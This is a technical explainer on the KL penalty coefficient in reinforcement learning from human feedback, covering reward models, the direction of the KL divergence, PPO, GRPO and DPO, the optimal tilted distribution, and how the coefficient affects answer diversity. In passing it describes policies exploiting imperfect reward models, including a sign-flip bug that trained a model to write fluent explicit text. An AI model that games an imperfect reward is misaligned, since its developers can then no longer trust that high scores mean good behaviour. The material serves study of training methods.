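# The KL coefficient in reinforcement learning from human feedback: reward, diversity and misleading recall

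## How RLHF uses a reference model and a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements as a numerical score, and the language model then trains to raise that score. Most versions also include a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from a fixed earlier version, called the reference model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a quantity from information theory, and the KL coefficient, or beta, sets its weight against the score. A large beta keeps the trained model close to the reference model. Lowering beta gives the score more influence, until at zero nothing in the objective ties the model to its starting point. Beta affects how good the answers become and also how varied they are, because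 a model can earn a high score by giving much the same well-rated answer every time.

### From predicting text to earning reward

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so for each prompt the model defines a probability distribution over all the answers it could write. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, treats this distribution as a policy, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Training shifts probability from some answers to others, and the user usually sees an answer drawn at random from the resulting distribution.

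A model that has only been pretrained on internet text continues a prompt but doesn't necessarily follow its instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts and OpenAI trained the model to make those answers more probable.

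Next came the reward model. For a further set of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each, and a copy of the language model, altered to output a single number, trained on every pair within a ranking. The loss for a pair is

−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The gap between two scores is therefore an estimate of the log odds that a person would prefer the first answer. A gap of 1 means a 73% chance, a gap of 2 means 88%. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing. These scores are rough: in a test by Ouyang and colleagues, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had trained on about 72% of the time, and the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

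In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, and a second copy stays frozen as the reference model. The policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable, without using any human-written answers. For mathematics or code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that returns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is called a verifiable reward.

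### KL divergence in two directions

For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P || Q) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome) × log( P(outcome) / Q(outcome) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the log of the ratio of their probability under P to their probability under Q. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Swapping P and Q generally changes the result, so KL is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one.

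Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The reverse KL, KL(policy || reference), is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or 0.37 nats. The forward KL, KL(reference || policy), is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51 nats. The gap between the two widens in more extreme cases:

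| Reference probability of B | Policy probability of B | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 2.76 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 2.76 | 0.69 |

In the middle row, the policy almost never gives B. The reverse KL barely changes, and it can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.693) however rare B becomes, while the forward KL grows without limit. In the last row, the policy has adopted an answer that the reference model almost never gives, and the reverse KL is the larger of the two. RLHF uses the reverse KL, so the penalty is small when the policy drops one of the reference model's answers and large when it adopts an answer the reference model hardly ever gives.

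### The objective and its computation

The policy trains to maximise

E[ r(x, y) ] − beta × KL(policy || reference)

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy wrote, and E is the average over both. The exact maximiser has a known form, with each answer's probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/beta).

Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so training code estimates the KL from samples. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, sets out the steps. The policy generates an answer. Both models then process that answer, the code looks up the probability each gave to the tokens that actually appear, and it subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities from the policy's. Since the probability of an answer is a product over its tokens, its log-ratio is a sum over its tokens, and the average of that sum over many sampled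 answers is the reverse KL. The reward for one answer becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − beta × log( policy(y | x) / reference(y | x) )

In the OpenAI implementations, the reward model scores the answer once, at the end, while the penalty applies at every token. If the policy gave a token probability 0.6 and the reference model gave it 0.2, the log-ratio is 1.10, and with beta at 0.05 the penalty reduces the reward by 0.055. A token that the policy gives less probability than the reference model does raises the reward slightly. The total penalty for a single answer can therefore be negative, although the average over the policy's answers must be zero or more.

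Ouyang and colleagues found that their models got worse at several public language benchmarks even with the KL penalty, so they added another term to the objective that rewards the policy for predicting ordinary pretraining text.

### PPO, GRPO, DPO and distillation

The OpenAI papers use an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). At each token, PPO compares the outcome with a prediction from an extra network, the value function, and raises the probability of tokens that turned out better than predicted. It also clips the ratio between a token's new and old probability, which removes the incentive to change the policy much in a single update.

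*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function. Instead, it samples a group of answers to the same question, 64 in that paper, and rates each by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's mean. GRPO also adds the KL penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, rather than including it in the reward.

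Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), treats this placement as a detail that varies between implementations, while *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's later reasoning models, lists it among the key differences from PPO. DeepSeek's stated reason was that a penalty inside the reward would complicate the comparison within the group. GRPO also estimates the KL differently, as reference/policy − log(reference/policy) − 1 at each token. For the token above, with probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.2 under the reference, this gives 0.43, where the plain log-ratio gives 1.10. With the probabilities swapped, it gives 0.90, where the log-ratio gives −1.10. GRPO's estimate is never negative, and its average over the policy's samples is still the reverse KL.

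Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the policy on a stored set of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or sampling. Beta appears in its loss, −log σ(beta × (log-ratio of the preferred answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer)), where each log-ratio is the log of the ratio between the answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model.

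Distillation trains a student model to match the output distribution of a teacher model. When the teacher generates the training text, the student minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(teacher || student). When the student generates the text and the teacher only supplies probabilities, the student minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student || teacher).

### From melodies to a feedback controller

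The penalty predates RLHF on large language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a small recurrent network on 30,000 songs and then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies obey rules of music theory, such as staying in key. They knew the rules were an incomplete account of good music, so they wanted the network to keep what it had learned from real songs. Their objective was

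E[r]/c − KL(policy || original network)

with c in the role that beta now plays. In a comparison run on the rules alone, the original network's average log-probability for the new notes fell to −3.65, about what random notes would get. The runs with the penalty kept more of the original distribution and still cut excessively repeated notes from 63% to almost none. As for the value of c, the researchers tried several and presented results for 0.5 because they found those melodies the most pleasing. For a second task, generating drug-like molecules, they used 2.85.

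Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, and ran into a practical problem. Two runs with the same beta and different random seeds could end at quite different KL values, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose the KL they wanted and let beta vary:

e = (current KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to the range −0.2 to 0.2

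new beta = old beta × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 9, the relative error is 0.5. The limit reduces this to 0.2, and beta rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, beta doubles in about 35 updates. The targets were 6 nats for a task that rewarded vivid description and 10 for one that rewarded cheerful text.

The controller has its own failure mode. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) compared PPO with and without it, starting from a beta of 0.05. With the controller, the reward began to drop partway through training because the policy had already drifted far and the KL term grew until it outweighed the reward. PPO with no KL control reached a higher reward at a much higher KL. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of a course based on the textbook that practitioners have since gone back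 to a small fixed beta or to none. The maintainers of TRL, a widely used training library, have deleted the controller from their code.

### Why researchers added the penalty

One reason for the KL penalty was to keep the text fluent. Ziegler and colleagues asked their judges only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. When they removed it, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly". A coding error in the same project showed the effects of the reward and the penalty separately. The error reversed the sign of the reward, but the model was still kept close to natural language. The judges had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write it fluently from any opening.

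*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two purposes for the KL penalty. The penalty is meant to preserve diversity by encouraging the policy to explore and deterring it from collapsing to a single mode, meaning one narrow cluster of similar outputs. It is also meant to keep the policy's summaries similar to those the reward model saw in training, where its scores were meaningful. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) says the penalty's main purpose is to limit the damage from reward errors, and proves that it fails to do so for some kinds of error.

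### Typical values, and why they do not compare

Work on summarisation has mostly used a beta between 0.02 and 0.05. Ziegler and colleagues fixed it at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Stiennon and colleagues used 0.05 on Reddit posts in 2020, and *REBEL* (2024) used the same value on the same kind of data for PPO and several rival algorithms. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used 0.02 in most runs and described the choice as ad hoc, made to reach a range of KL that seemed reasonable. Ouyang and colleagues got their best results between about 0.01 and 0.02, and poor ones at both 0 and 2. The PPO experiments in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) used 0.02 and 0.03 because a minimal search showed some improvement in learning at those values. In GRPO training, DeepSeek used 0.04 for its 2024 mathematics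 model and 0.001 for its 2025 reasoning model, R1-Zero.

The effect of beta depends on the scale of the reward, so that last step can't be read as a fortyfold loosening from the beta values alone. Dividing the whole objective by beta gives E[r]/beta − KL, the form that Jaques and colleagues used, and leaves the best policy unchanged. The best policy therefore depends only on the reward divided by beta. For example, a reward that runs from 0 to 1 with beta at 0.001 gives the same best policy as the same reward rescaled to run from 0 to 100 with beta at 0.1.

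Reward scales differ. Ziegler and colleagues normalised their reward model to a variance of 1 on the reference model's outputs, while Stiennon and colleagues adjusted only the mean. Both papers summarised Reddit posts, but we can't tell from their coefficients of 0.03 and 0.05 which policy was held closer to its reference model. GRPO rescales the reward separately for each question. With a 0-or-1 reward, correct and incorrect answers end up 2 units apart on a question the policy gets right half the time, and about 8 units apart on one it gets right once in 64 tries. The same beta therefore counts for a quarter as much, relative to the reward, on the harder question.

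The reference model can change too. The iterative version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* replaces it with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty only measures movement since the last replacement. Notation for the coefficient also varies between papers. Lambert writes it as lambda, *REBEL* writes it as gamma, and some papers write the weight on the KL term as 1/beta, so a larger beta means a weaker penalty.

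### The move to zero

Many recent runs with verifiable rewards set beta to zero, partly to save memory and computation, since the reference model has to be stored and has to process every sampled answer. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits the term "for simplicity and memory saving". A stronger argument is that a program that checks a final answer is much harder to exploit than a learned model of human preferences, as Lambert points out, so the main reason for the penalty applies less. The practice has also spread somewhat to rewards that don't rely on strict checking. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) reports training with no KL term on a reward that combines accuracy with the word overlap between a model's answers to paraphrased questions.

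By 2026 the developers of large tool-using models had largely dropped the KL penalty too. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up improvement, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 include no reference model. In their work on TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set it to zero. A more pressing problem for them was that, in long tasks with many steps, the copy of the model that generates the answers and the copy being trained can come to assign different probabilities to the same tokens. Newer methods limit that difference but not the distance from the starting model. Where the reward still comes from a learned model of human preferences, Lambert describes the KL penalty as the most popular form of restraint as of 2026.

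## The output distribution that each coefficient selects

For any beta above zero, exactly one distribution over answers maximises reward minus the KL penalty, and it has a short formula. The formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution. A neural network can't, and its training may also stop early, so a trained model can end up some way from this optimum.

### Deriving the optimum

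Take a single prompt and write q(y) for the probability that a policy gives to answer y. The objective is

J(q) = sum over y of q(y) × [ r(y) − beta × log( q(y) / reference(y) ) ]

Suppose a tiny amount of probability moves from answer A to answer B. The derivative of q × log(q/reference) with respect to q is log(q/reference) + 1. The 1s cancel between the two answers, so J changes in proportion to

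[ r(B) − beta × log( q(B)/reference(B) ) ] − [ r(A) − beta × log( q(A)/reference(A) ) ]

If this difference is positive, the move improves J, and if it is negative, the opposite move does. At the maximum no move helps, so the quantity in brackets must equal the same constant, c, for every answer. Solving for q gives

q(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) × exp( −c/beta )

The last factor is the same for all answers, and the probabilities must sum to 1, so it has to be 1/Z, where Z is the sum of reference(y) × exp(r(y)/beta) over all answers. Therefore

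optimum(y) = reference(y) × exp( r(y)/beta ) / Z

Here is the calculation for three answers with beta at 1:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.48 | 0.53 |

Z is 2.79, the sum of the fourth column. Reward minus penalty is 1.03 for every answer. Answer C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of 0.97. Answer A has a reward of 0 and a penalty of −1.03, which is negative because the optimum gives A less probability than the reference model does.

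*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to work in information theory from 1966 and 1975. The formula also explains the DPO loss. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = beta × log( optimum(y)/reference(y) ) + beta × log Z. The term with Z cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's, leaving beta times the difference between their log-ratios. DPO takes the reward model's loss and replaces the gap between two scores with this quantity.

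### Training as distribution matching

Substituting that expression for the reward back into the objective gives

J(q) = beta × [ log Z − KL(q || optimum) ]

Because neither beta nor Z depends on q, raising the penalised reward J is equivalent to lowering the policy's reverse KL from the optimum. J reaches its maximum, beta × log Z, only when the two distributions match. Dymetman (2026) stresses in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the equivalence also holds within any restricted set of policies, where the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest reverse KL from the optimum. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the gradient of J points in the direction that reduces this KL fastest.

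The KL divergence in the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and it starts at zero. A second KL divergence, which measures how far the policy is from the optimum, starts above zero and falls as training succeeds. In the three-answer example, J starts at 0.70, the reference model's average reward, and can rise to 1.03.

This makes the penalised reward useful for comparing training methods, and *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends it for that reason. It ranks policies at a given beta, but showing how far the best of them is from the optimum also requires Z, the average of exp(r/beta) over the reference model's answers. With 0-or-1 rewards, *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) estimates the ceiling, beta log Z, by sampling the reference model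 several times per question. Subtracting the measured penalised reward J from this ceiling and dividing by beta gives an estimate of the remaining KL to the optimal policy.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole trajectories, in which a language model acts over many steps, calling tools and reading the results. The reward is assigned to the full sequence of states. When the environment is random, a policy may be unable to match the formula exactly, because the formula also reweights the environment's responses and the policy can change only its own actions.

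### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) showed in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that the formula for the optimum is an instance of Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales the result to give a posterior. Here the reference model is the prior, exp(r/beta) is the likelihood and the optimum is the posterior. For example, if beta is 1 and the reward is the log of the probability that a text is inoffensive, then exp(r) is that probability, and the optimum is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. J is, up to scale, an evidence lower bound, and RLHF is a form of variational inference, which approximates a posterior by searching for the closest distribution in a manageable family.

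Most rewards are not log-probabilities, so the term "likelihood" is partly figurative here. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the terms "pseudo-likelihood" and generalised Bayes update for both human-preference and verifiable rewards.

On this reading, beta sets the strength of the evidence. Halving beta squares exp(r/beta), as if the same evidence had arrived twice. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a very weak penalty to treating the evidence as absolute truth, and a strong penalty to a modest update. The same arithmetic applies to runs that periodically replace the reference model with the current policy. If every round reaches its optimum, ten rounds at a beta of 0.1 multiply the original distribution by exp(r/0.1) ten times, which gives the same distribution as one round at 0.01.

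Korbak and his co-authors concluded more broadly that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Maximising reward alone leads to a policy that produces only the top-scoring text, which they argued would be undesirable even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. Methods that match a target distribution without reinforcement learning work about as well as RLHF, so Korbak and his co-authors credited RLHF's success to the matching. They proposed treating the choice of target distribution and the method of approximating it as separate problems, each with its own way of going wrong. The target can also be approximated without training, for example by sampling from the reference model and discarding unacceptable outputs.

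Critics object that this gives the reference distribution too much weight. They argue that if one answer is best, a policy should usually give it rather than sample from a range of answers. If a user wants ten different solutions, the objective should reward variety directly, for example by rewarding each new attempt for solving the problem given that the earlier ones failed. They consider staying close to the statistics of web text a roundabout way to get variety. Defenders reply that no reward model is perfect, and that the reference model supplies information about sensible text that the reward lacks. Some of the disagreement is about the model's purpose, since concentrating on one action suits a decision-maker better than it suits a system meant to represent what people know and how uncertain that knowledge is.

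The mathematics doesn't settle this, but it supports the critics on one point. The penalty preserves whatever variety the reference model has, which may not be the variety anyone wants. Korbak and colleagues conceded that the Bayesian view offered little guidance on choosing beta and did not yet explain why reward in RLHF experiments grows roughly with the square root of the KL.

### The reward-KL curve

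The optimum itself goes a long way towards explaining the square root. Let s = 1/beta, so that s is 0 at the reference model and grows as the penalty weakens. Write E for the average reward under the optimum at s, and Var for the variance of the reward there. Three steps give the curve:

- The derivative of log Z with respect to s is E, because differentiating exp(s × r) brings down a factor of r.
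- The derivative of E is Var. Raising s moves probability towards above-average rewards, and the more the rewards differ, the faster the average rises.
- The KL of the optimum from the reference model is s × E − log Z. Its derivative is E + s × Var − E, which leaves s × Var.

Dividing the derivative of E by the derivative of the KL gives 1/s, or beta. At the optimum, a small increase in KL therefore raises the average reward at a rate of beta per nat. If beta is 0.05, one more nat would add about 0.05 to the average reward. Beyond the optimum, further increases in KL add less reward than penalty.

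Every point on this curve has the highest reward possible for its KL. If another distribution had the same KL and a higher reward, it would also have a higher J, which contradicts the derivation. A limit on KL and a penalty on KL therefore select the same family of distributions, as Mroueh (2024) sets out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. Choosing a KL target, as with Ziegler's controller, means choosing a point on the curve, and beta is the slope at that point.

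Close to the reference model, Var hardly changes, so the reward gain is about s × Var and the KL about s² × Var / 2. Eliminating s gives

reward gain ≈ √( 2 × Var × KL )

When the reference model's rewards follow a normal distribution, the square-root formula holds exactly at any distance from the reference model. If the rewards have a standard deviation of 1, a gain of 1 requires a divergence of 0.5 nats, a gain of 2 requires 2 nats and a gain of 4 requires 8. Mroueh proves that no policy can exceed the gain given by the formula, whatever algorithm produced it, provided the tails of the reward under the reference model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with the variance in the formula.

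For rewards of any shape, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, give an exact expression:

reward gain at the optimum = beta × [ KL(optimum || reference) + KL(reference || optimum) ]

The optimum's average reward exceeds the reference model's by beta times the sum of the two KL divergences between them, one in each direction. This follows from the formula for the optimum, which makes log(optimum/reference) equal to r/beta minus a constant. Averaging that log-ratio under the optimum gives one divergence, averaging it under the reference model gives minus the other, and the constant cancels when the second average is subtracted from the first. Researchers at Apple show how to estimate the whole curve of best achievable reward against KL before any training, by drawing answers from the reference model and weighting each by exp(r/beta).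 On a safety task and a summarisation task, PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of the estimated curve. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. The estimate can't represent a KL above log n with n weighted samples, so reaching 10 nats takes at least 22,000 samples for a prompt.

### Very large and very small coefficients

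As beta grows, exp(r/beta) approaches 1 for every answer, so the optimum approaches the reference model. As beta shrinks towards zero, small differences in reward produce large ratios of probability, and the optimum puts nearly all its probability on the highest-reward answers that the reference model can produce. If several answers tie for the highest reward, they share that probability in proportion to their reference probabilities.

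In physics, the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution, with beta as the temperature and negative reward as the energy. Song and Zhu (2026), in *Potential emergence in LLM agents*, used this parallel to test the formula on Qwen3.5-9B. To avoid summing over all texts, they sorted the model's outputs into a few choices, either which of 8 safety tests to run next or which of 12 steps to take in a physics problem. They measured the probability of each choice before training, then trained the model for eight rounds with PPO, updating the reference model after every round.

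The changes that the formula predicted from the initial probabilities correlated with the measured changes at 0.76 for the safety task and 0.89 for the physics task. Song and Zhu obtained these correlations only after replacing the nominal beta with an effective one, about three times as large for the safety task and three and a half times as large for the physics task. They attribute the difference to the finite number of training updates. By the last round, the nominal value was 0.047, but the model behaved as if beta were about 0.15. Because they fitted the multiplier to the same training runs, the correlations support the predicted pattern of changes but not their overall size.

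### Rewards of 0 and 1

With a verifiable reward, everything about the optimum except the mix of answers depends on beta and one other number, the probability a that the reference model is correct. Each correct answer's weight grows by a factor of exp(1/beta), and each incorrect answer's weight stays as it was. Z is then (1 − a) + a × exp(1/beta), and the probability m that the optimum is correct satisfies

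m / (1 − m) = exp(1/beta) × a / (1 − a)

The KL of the optimum from the reference model is

KL = m × log( m/a ) + (1 − m) × log( (1 − m)/(1 − a) )

Suppose the reference model is correct 20% of the time and has three ways of being correct: a common method that it uses in 15% of its answers, a less common one in 4% and a rare one in 1%. The optimum at each beta is as follows:

| Beta | Correct | KL (nats) | Common method | Less common | Rare |
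|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 0 | 15% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.11 | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.47 | 49% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 1.45 | 73% | 19% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 1.61 | 75% | 20% | 5% |

The three methods keep their ratio of 15 to 4 to 1 in every row, apart from rounding. They have the same reward, so each value of beta multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) uses this property as its benchmark for what ideal reinforcement learning would do to equally correct answers. Lowering beta removes the incorrect answers without changing the proportions of the correct ones. When two answers have different rewards, the ratio between them does depend on beta.

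Most of the change happens between a beta of 1 and a beta of 0.2. Below 0.1 the distribution changes very little, since the KL is already close to its limit of −log 0.2, or 1.609. If the reward were a plain 0 or 1, the betas of 0.04 and 0.001 that DeepSeek used would select practically the same distribution for a question like this one. Any difference between two such runs on this question would have to come from the training process.

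On harder questions the same beta selects a different success rate. At 0.2, the optimum is correct 97% of the time if the reference model is correct 20% of the time, but only 60% of the time if the reference model is correct 1% of the time. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing the success rate and deriving beta from it:

beta = 1 / [ log( m/(1 − m) ) + log( (1 − a)/a ) ]

For a target success rate of 90%, this gives a beta of 0.23 when the reference model is correct 10% of the time and 0.45 when it is correct half the time. When the reference model is already correct 90% of the time, beta is infinite and the model needs no change. The method requires an estimate of a, the reference model's success rate, which can be obtained by checking a batch of its samples. If the questions in a training set vary in difficulty, each would need its own beta.

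### The filtered model and the tie at zero

As beta falls towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference model restricted to correct outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Dymetman calls this the filtered model. In the example, it uses the three methods 75%, 20% and 5% of the time. Anyone with a checker can sample from it without training by drawing answers from the reference model until one passes, which takes five attempts on average in the example.

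The filtered model is the always-correct distribution closest to the reference model. For any always-correct distribution q,

KL(q || reference) = log(1/a) + KL(q || filtered model)

The log(1/a) term is the minimum KL for a policy that is never wrong, which is 1.61 nats in the example. The remainder measures how far q departs from the original mix of correct answers. A policy that always used the rare method, in the same words each time, would have a KL of at least 4.61 nats. That is 3.00 nats more than the filtered model, and the policy would not be correct any more often.

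The optimum never equals the filtered model when beta is above zero, because it still gives incorrect answers some probability and the filtered model gives them none. As beta falls, the forward KL, KL(filtered model || optimum), shrinks to zero, but the reverse KL, KL(optimum || filtered model), stays infinite. A developer therefore can't make the filtered model the direct target of the usual reverse-KL training, because the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that gives incorrect answers any probability.

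Setting beta to exactly zero is different from letting it approach zero. At zero, the objective is the average reward alone, so every distribution that is always correct scores 1. The filtered model therefore ties with the policy that uses only the rare method and with every mixture of the two. With any positive beta, the filtered model scores higher than any other always-correct distribution q, by beta × KL(q || filtered model). If the rare method consists of a single answer, the filtered model's margin over the rare-method policy is 0.30 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.003 at a beta of 0.001. The latter is small compared with the reward of 1 for a correct answer.

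When the coefficient is zero, the starting point and the training algorithm determine which of the tied distributions a run approaches. Nicolicioiu and colleagues note that training starts from the reference model and rarely runs to convergence, so the policy usually stays fairly close to that model even without a penalty. Lambert shows one such run, in which GRPO trained the open model OLMo-2-7B with beta at zero for about a million episodes. The reward climbed steadily, while the KL from the reference model rose and then fluctuated.

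## Which high-reward answers keep their probability

The formula for the optimum makes it possible to compare two answers without knowing anything about the others. Dividing the optimum's probability for answer A by its probability for answer B cancels Z, and taking logs leaves

log( optimum(A) / optimum(B) ) = log( reference(A) / reference(B) ) + ( r(A) − r(B) ) / beta

The log-odds of A against B are the log of the ratio of their probabilities. Under the optimal policy, they equal the log-odds under the reference model plus the reward difference divided by beta. This equation also holds for the total probabilities of two groups of answers if all the answers within a group earn the same reward, so A and B can stand for two modes, such as two methods of proof that each come in many wordings. GX-Chen and colleagues use the equation to work out which answers a perfectly trained policy would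 keep. They conclude that the optimal policy under common settings is often concentrated on one kind of answer, even with unlimited computing power.

### Comparing two answers

If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the odds between them depend only on the reward gap and beta. A gap equal to beta makes the higher-reward answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a gap of five times beta makes it 148 times as likely. With beta at 0.001, a gap of 0.1 is a hundred times beta, and the odds are about 2.7 × 10^43 to 1. A learned reward model rarely gives two answers the same score, and at this beta even a gap of 0.01, which could easily be noise, produces odds of 22,000 to 1.

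An exponential is never zero, so the optimum gives some probability to every answer that the reference model can produce. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) takes this as proof that the penalty prevents mode collapse, the opposite conclusion from the same formula. But an answer with a probability of 10^−43 will never be sampled in practice.

When rewards are equal, beta drops out of the equation, as it did for the three correct methods in the earlier example. GX-Chen and colleagues list equal verifiable rewards among the settings that lead to a concentrated optimum, but whether they do depends on the reference model. The optimum keeps the reference model's ratio between two correct methods, whether that is a thousand to one or one to one.

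When rewards and reference probabilities both differ, the two terms can have opposite signs. Suppose B earns more reward and A has the higher reference probability. They are equally likely under the optimum when

beta = ( r(B) − r(A) ) / log( reference(A) / reference(B) )

Above this value A is more likely, and below it B is. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the prediction on a toy distribution over 100 tokens with two high-reward peaks. The first had a reward of 0.75, and the second had a reward of 1 but only about a seventh of the first's reference probability. The formula gives a switch at a beta of 0.132. As predicted, the trained distributions favoured the first peak at a beta of 0.15 and the second at 0.10. Their proposed method, MARA, adjusts the rewards so that all good answers meet the condition for a tie.

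### A worked example with four answers

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, A, B, C and D. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.50, 0.40, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 0.8, 0.8 and 1.

At a beta of 0.1, exp(r/beta) is 1 for A, 2,981 for B and C, and 22,026 for D. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.5, 1,192, 268 and 220, which add up to 1,681. Dividing each by that sum gives the row for 0.1 below, and the other rows follow the same way. Entropy, in the last column, is the average of −log(probability). It is 0 when one answer is certain and 1.39 when all four are equally likely.

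| Beta | A | B | C | D | Average reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.56 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 0.054 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
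| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

As beta falls, D becomes more probable than A at 0.26, than C at 0.09 and than B at 0.054. When beta is 0.02, D has 99.8% of the probability. B and C together have only 0.2%, although each earns 80% of the top reward. The ratio of B to C stays at 40 to 9 throughout.

B gains probability at first and then loses it. With s = 1/beta as before, the log of an answer's probability under the optimum is log(reference) + s × reward − log Z. The derivative of log Z with respect to s is the average reward, so the log-probability changes at the rate

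reward of the answer − average reward

As beta falls, an answer gains probability until the average reward exceeds that answer's reward. B has a reward of 0.8, so its share peaks at 76% near a beta of 0.19, where the average reaches 0.8, and shrinks at lower betas. Only the answers with the highest reward keep gaining probability as beta approaches zero.

As beta falls, entropy first rises slightly, from 0.98 to 1.02, because the optimum takes probability from the reference model's most common answer. It then falls to 0.73 as B becomes dominant, rises to about 0.96 near a beta of 0.06 as D's probability approaches B's, and then drops towards zero. The optima at betas of 0.5 and 0.054 have the same entropy to two decimal places, but the first gives the worthless answer 17% of the time and the second almost never does. If the reference model had given all four answers equal probability, entropy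 would have been ln 4 minus the KL from the reference model, and lowering beta could only have reduced it.

### Does the direction of the KL matter?

Many researchers attribute the loss of variety to the reverse KL. In the usual account, minimising the reverse KL is "mode-seeking", meaning it settles on one mode, while minimising the forward KL is "mass-covering" and spreads probability over all of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, blame mode-seeking for GRPO's tendency to repeat the first successful solution it finds. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, argue that researchers have overlooked the choice of divergence as a way to keep reasoning models diverse.

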